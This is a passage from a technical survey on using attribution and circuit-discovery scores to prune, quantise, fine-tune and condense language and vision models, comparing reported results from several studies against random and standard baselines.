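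They removed filters from older, convolutional networks, and neurons or attention heads from the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They averaged each component's relevance over ten reference images for each of three classes. The table shows how much they could remove while keeping 95% of the original accuracy at distinguishing those three classes.

| Model and component | LRP tuned for pruning | LRP tuned for explanation | Integrated Gradients | Random choice |
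|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, filters | 26% | 23% | 7% | 6% |
| ResNet-50, filters | 45% | 45% | 15% | 5% |
| ViT-B/16, neurons | 57% | 51% | 33% | 26% |
| ViT-B/16, attention heads | 66% | 51% | 39% | 47% |

The first column leads partly because Hatefi and colleagues chose the LRP rules that gave the highest accuracy after pruning. The last row shows that a good explanation method can work poorly for pruning. Integrated Gradients did worse than choosing heads at random, and the rules designed for faithful explanations did only slightly better. The gains also depend on the task being easy. When two of the convolutional networks had to distinguish all 1,000 classes, removing more than a few percent of their parameters clearly lowered accuracy.

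Pruning worked best when it removed components with relevance near zero first, before those with negative relevance. A component's total relevance can be near zero because strong paths through it cancel, as in the silent neuron. Removing such a neuron does little harm as long as its paths keep cancelling, so component scores may be good enough if the pruned model will only receive inputs like the reference images.

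### Pruning weights in language models

Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, used LRP to score individual weights, which are edges in a graph whose nodes are neurons. They scored the weights on 128 passages of web text, then removed half the weights in each row of the linear layers without retraining.

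The table compares LRP with removing the smallest weights and with Wanda, a pruning method that scores a weight by its size and the activations that reach it. It gives average accuracy over a range of tasks, with perplexity in brackets. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, so lower is better.

| Model | Original | Smallest weights removed | Wanda | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
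| TinyLlama | 48.7% (8.0) | 41.4% (24.4) | 45.5% (11.5) | 44.7% (11.9) |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.7% (5.5) | 51.3% (16.1) | 55.9% (6.9) | 54.7% (7.1) |
| Llama 3 8B | 63.9% (6.1) | 38.8% (206.8) | 57.1% (9.9) | 55.2% (9.8) |

LRP was far better than removing the smallest weights but slightly less accurate than Wanda on all three models. Wanda ignores what happens to a signal after it passes through a weight, whereas LRP adds up every route from that weight to the output. Including those routes therefore gave no advantage in general compression with this amount of reference text, though LRP did better than Wanda with more text.

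Tracing routes through the network helped more when the aim of pruning was to preserve a single task. In the 125-million-parameter OPT model, pruning with LRP removed more weights than pruning with Wanda or plain gradients before performance on the IOI task fell. This makes sense because a weight can carry a strong signal that is unrelated to the names in the task.

Hatefi and colleagues also used LRP to make OPT less toxic. They looked for neurons with high relevance on 93 prompts that produce toxic text and low relevance on ordinary text. Removing 100 neurons, about 0.3% of those in the chosen layers, reduced toxicity without raising perplexity on Wikipedia text. However, they report the reduction on the same 93 prompts they used to choose the neurons, so it is weak evidence that toxicity would fall on new prompts.

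### When a faithful circuit prunes badly

A random baseline is essential for judging these methods. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) includes one in its tests of CircuitKIT, a software library that uses circuits to prune, compress or retrain models. CircuitKIT gives each component one score, even when the scores come from a method designed for edges, such as EAP. This makes it easy to change the scores and keep everything else the same.

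One test measured the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, after 30% of its attention heads and MLP blocks were removed. The original model had an accuracy of 75.5% on BoolQ and a perplexity of 11.05 on Wikipedia text.

| Scores used to choose components | Type of method | Share of accuracy kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | Standard pruning | 102.7% | 93.6 |
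| IBCircuit | Circuit | 98.6% | 156.2 |
| EAP-GP | Circuit | 92.7% | 56.0 |
| EAP | Circuit | 86.6% | 90.0 |
| EAP-IG | Circuit | 57.1% | 35.5 |
| Random | Control | 51.9% | 340,000 |
| CD-T | Circuit | 50.2% | 1,407 |
| Weight size | Standard pruning | 50.1% | 3,335 |
| Wanda | Standard pruning | 50.1% | 13,000 |

IBCircuit, which trains a mask over the components, beat the random choice by a wide margin but not Taylor, a standard pruning score based on gradients. EAP-IG was little better than random on accuracy, although it had the lowest perplexity. Every method made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text, which the BoolQ score alone would not show. The unit being pruned also matters a lot, since Wanda works well on single weights but collapsed on whole heads and blocks.

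Across ten scoring methods, circuits that were more faithful under patching tended to prune worse, with a rank correlation of −0.78. This figure comes from one model, one task and one random seed, and Seth and colleagues report that the sign of the relationship changes between tasks. Still, the result shows that a high faithfulness score does not guarantee good pruning.

One reason is that pruning works like zero ablation, while patching keeps whatever the counterfactual prompt has in common with the clean one. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a circuit for refusing harmful requests reproduced 85% of the model's refusal behaviour when tested by patching. But when everything outside the circuit was set to zero, it favoured complying with those requests.

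*Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning in Large Language Models* scores heads by masking them on a small set of reasoning problems and measuring the loss in performance, then uses the scores to decide which weights to remove. Masking measures the effect of removing a head directly rather than estimating it from gradients. However, the method still scores individual heads, not paths, and a head may look dispensable because another head compensates when it is masked.

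Seth and colleagues also tested quantisation, which saves memory by storing numbers with fewer bits. They stored most weights with 3 bits and used component scores to choose which parts to keep at higher precision. Accuracy after quantisation correlated with faithfulness under zero ablation (0.73) but had no clear relationship with faithfulness under patching (0.23). Using the scores brought no demonstrated gain, and the researchers conclude only that it was not significantly worse than treating all components alike.

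### Choosing which weights to train

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights to improve its performance on a task. If a circuit identifies the parts that matter for the task, training only those parts might work better or do less damage to the model's other abilities. Seth and colleagues tested this by training only the weights of the highest-scoring 30% of components in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using 500 BoolQ questions. For comparison, they also trained the full model and, separately, a random selection of components of the same size as the high-scoring set.

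The best result for a circuit method was 69.7%, with IBCircuit, against 66.7% for random components, a difference of nine questions in a test of 300. Over 16 combinations of scoring method and model, circuit selection was on average 0.1 percentage points worse than random selection. Training only 30% of the components did protect the model's general abilities. Perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed between 11.7 and 14.1 with either kind of selection, while training all the weights raised it to between 14.2 and 22.0. Random selection gave the same protection as circuit selection, so the benefit came from leaving 70% of the components unchanged, regardless of which ones.

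Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, had more success with CircuitLoRA. It builds on LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. This addition is the product of two thin matrices, whose width, called the rank, determines how many numbers training can adjust.

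CircuitLoRA gives a higher rank to the layers where the circuit changes most:

1. Find a circuit in the original model with EAP-IG, and another after ordinary fine-tuning.
2. Measure how much each edge's score changed, and add up the changes in each layer.
3. Choose the five layers with the largest totals.
4. Fine-tune the original model again, with a higher rank in those five layers.

They tested it on arithmetic tasks with Pythia-1.4B, a language model with 1.4 billion parameters. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Size" is the share of parameters that training could adjust.

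| Method | Size | Add or subtract | Multiply or divide | Continue a sequence | Least common multiple | Evaluate a function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 18.3 | 39.8 | 15.7 | 18.8 | 32.0 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.88% | 78.4 | 95.5 | 83.4 | 91.2 | 97.3 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 1.75% | 80.5 | 96.3 | 92.7 | 92.8 | 98.6 |
| Higher rank in five random layers | 0.72% | 77.5 | 95.5 | 81.7 | 90.4 | 97.7 |
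| CircuitLoRA | 0.72% | 82.7 | 96.0 | 92.2 | 92.6 | 99.4 |

CircuitLoRA beat the random choice of layers by an average of 4.0 percentage points at the same size. It roughly matched LoRA with rank 32 while training fewer than half as many parameters. A larger version beat its own random control by an average of 2.0 points. The paper lists a rank of 32 for that version's ordinary layers, but the reported size fits a rank of 16.

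The method also helped with two-step problems such as "(61 − 45) × 45 =", where accuracy was 67.2%, compared with 62.3% for random layers. When Wang, Hu and colleagues chose the layers by combining the circuits for the separate steps, accuracy was 65.5%. Circuits from simpler tasks may therefore help somewhat in training for a task that combines them.

This is the best evidence so far that edge scores can improve accuracy, but the scores are used only to rank layers. A simpler measure, such as how much each layer's weights changed in the first round of fine-tuning, might have picked the same five layers. The main comparison also covers only the trained tasks, so it does not show what the model lost on other tasks. It also leaves out the compute used in the first round.

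The two fine-tuning studies used different models and tasks, so their results need not conflict. It may also matter that CircuitKIT's selection depends on what each component does before training, while CircuitLoRA's depends on what training changed. A model may have no useful circuit yet for a skill it hasn't learned, so training it once and checking what changed could be an easier way to find where the skill will form.

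### Training a behaviour into fewer edges

Edge scores can also guide training whose purpose is to make the model easier to analyse. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, retrains a model so that a chosen behaviour depends on fewer edges. Each edge from a sender $w$ to a receiver $r$ has a gate $z_{wr}$, which is 1 if the edge is open and 0 if it is closed. The receiver gets

$$x_r = \sum_w \big[z_{wr}\, a_w + (1 - z_{wr})\, \tilde{a}_w\big]$$

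where $a_w$ and $\tilde{a}_w$ are the sender's clean and counterfactual outputs. The procedure starts with every edge open and repeats four steps:

1. Score the open edges with a version of EAP-IG.
2. Close the 30% with the lowest scores.
3. Train a LoRA addition until the model's predictions through the remaining edges resemble those of the original model.
4. Keep the change if accuracy on the task stays within 5 percentage points of the full model's and perplexity on other text rises by at most 5%. Otherwise, undo it and try a smaller cut.

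The third step trains the model to match the original model's predictions rather than the correct answers. If it were trained on the correct answers, it could learn a new way to do the task through the remaining edges.

Senthil Kumar tested four behaviours in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the final circuit was smaller than the one EAP-IG found in the original model, on average by a factor of 8.1. The same search without retraining gave circuits 7.4 times as large, so retraining accounts for most of the reduction. The edge scores also matter, since closing edges in random order gave circuits 50 times as large.

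For indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, the condensed circuit had 24 heads, 17 of which were also in the 26-head circuit that researchers had found by hand. A circuit from the original model needed 61 heads to reach similar accuracy, and it contained 25 of the 26 heads found by hand. The condensed circuit included all three name movers but only five of the eight backup name movers.

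None of this improves the model's performance. The retrained model had about the same accuracy on the chosen tasks, and its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by a median of 9%, more than the 5% allowed on the procedure's own test text. The circuit doesn't run faster either, because closed edges still carry values from a counterfactual prompt.

Condensation makes thorough tests possible. In 19 cases, the circuit had at most 13 edges, few enough to test every subset, and in 11 of these no smaller subset would have been enough. A person could list every path through a circuit of that size, so condensation could make path analysis practical in models where searching for paths is too slow. The paths would belong to the retrained model, but that model gives the same answer as the original on a median of 96.5% of test examples.

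### Choosing a route for each input

Another way to improve a model is to change the route each input takes through it. *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2025) does this by skipping some layers and repeating others. *C3PO* (2025) works with mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer has several alternative MLPs, called experts, and a small router sets how much each one contributes. C3PO adjusts the router's proportions for each input.

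Methods like these can optimise routes directly by trying one, checking the result and trying another. If a new route gives better answers, the model's usual route was not the best available, but the better route was found without attribution.

Attribution might shorten the search. A model with 32 layers has $3^{32}$, or nearly two quadrillion, possible routes if it can skip each layer, use it once or use it twice. Layers that contribute little, or that push towards a wrong answer, would be natural to skip first. But path scores only describe paths that already exist in a network. Repeating a layer creates new paths, which have no scores until someone runs the changed network.

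It is also unclear which answer to attribute. On a practice question with a known answer, an analyst can look for paths that support or oppose that answer. On a new question, the analyst can only use the scores to explain the answer the model already favours, which may be wrong. A direct search has the same problem if it evaluates routes by whether they give the right answer. A useful experiment would compare searches that try routes in random order, by layer score and by path score, with the same fixed number of trial runs per question.

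### Why a faithful score may not improve the model

A faithful attribution score describes what a model does, including its mistakes. If a model gets a sum wrong, the highest-scoring path may be the one that produces the wrong digit, and preserving or strengthening that path would do the same to the error. *RESCUE* (2026) makes the related criticism that fast circuit-finding methods look for the edges that preserve a behaviour instead of those that cause errors. Its method trains a mask using feedback from several of the model's attempts at a task.

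Attribution can be used to find candidates for correction, but not to determine which ones are undesirable. Correcting an error therefore requires outside information about what the model should do, such as the human judgements in SHIFT.

Even when a correction targets the right part of the network, a backup may undo it. In pruning, redundancy can help because the backup keeps the model working, but only if the backup is not pruned too.

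A path can also serve several tasks. Its score for one task doesn't show whether cutting it would harm the others, so Senthil Kumar checks perplexity before accepting each cut.

### A fair test of path information

To test whether scoring paths helps more than scoring components or edges, researchers would have to calculate all three kinds of scores using the same model, attribution formula and reference examples. Each set of scores would then guide the same intervention, such as removing 5% of the model's neurons or training 1% of its weights.

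Comparing path scores with edge scores is difficult because the scores must first be converted to a common unit. With a complete method, the contributions of all paths through an edge add up to the edge's own contribution. Path scores summed this way would select the same edges as edge scores, so the experiment would find no difference even if path information were useful. Path information can affect the outcome only if the conversion keeps information that summing loses, or if the intervention acts on the paths themselves.

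One way to choose which neuron to remove is to add up the sizes of each neuron's path contributions, ignoring their signs. Suppose a developer can remove one of two neurons. On the reference inputs, neuron U has paths that contribute +5 and −5, and neuron V has a single path that contributes +1. U's total is 10 and V's is 1.

| | Neuron U | Neuron V |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of path contributions | 0 | 1 |
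| Sum of their sizes | 10 | 1 |
| Change in output if removed, inputs like the reference ones | 0 | 1 |
| Change in output if removed, inputs where U's negative path is silent | 5 | 1 |

Pruning by the ordinary component score removes U, but pruning by the sizes of the path contributions removes V. If U's negative path is inactive on a share $q$ of future inputs, removing U changes the output by $5q$ on average, while removing V always changes it by 1. Removing V is therefore better only if $q$ is above 20%. This advantage wouldn't show up in a test that uses only inputs like the reference ones, so the experiment also needs unfamiliar inputs.

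The other option is to cut components, edges and paths directly. Permanent path cuts need extra computation, which should count towards the budget. Since the cuts differ in strength, researchers could adjust each one until it removes the same amount of an unwanted behaviour, then compare the losses on other tasks.

Either experiment would need controls that many of the studies above lack. Comparing the results with those from a random selection of the same size would show whether the scores matter, as it did for fine-tuning with CircuitKIT. Comparing them with results from a score that takes little compute, such as Wanda, would show whether attribution is worth the extra compute. The researchers should also repeat the experiment with several random seeds, choose any settings on separate data, and let backups respond as they would in normal use.

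No published study appears to make this comparison. CircuitKIT comes closest in design, because users can change the scoring method while keeping the intervention fixed, but its interventions use component scores. The MIB benchmark compares a path search with edge methods, but only after converting the path scores to edge scores, and it does not test whether the scores can improve a model.
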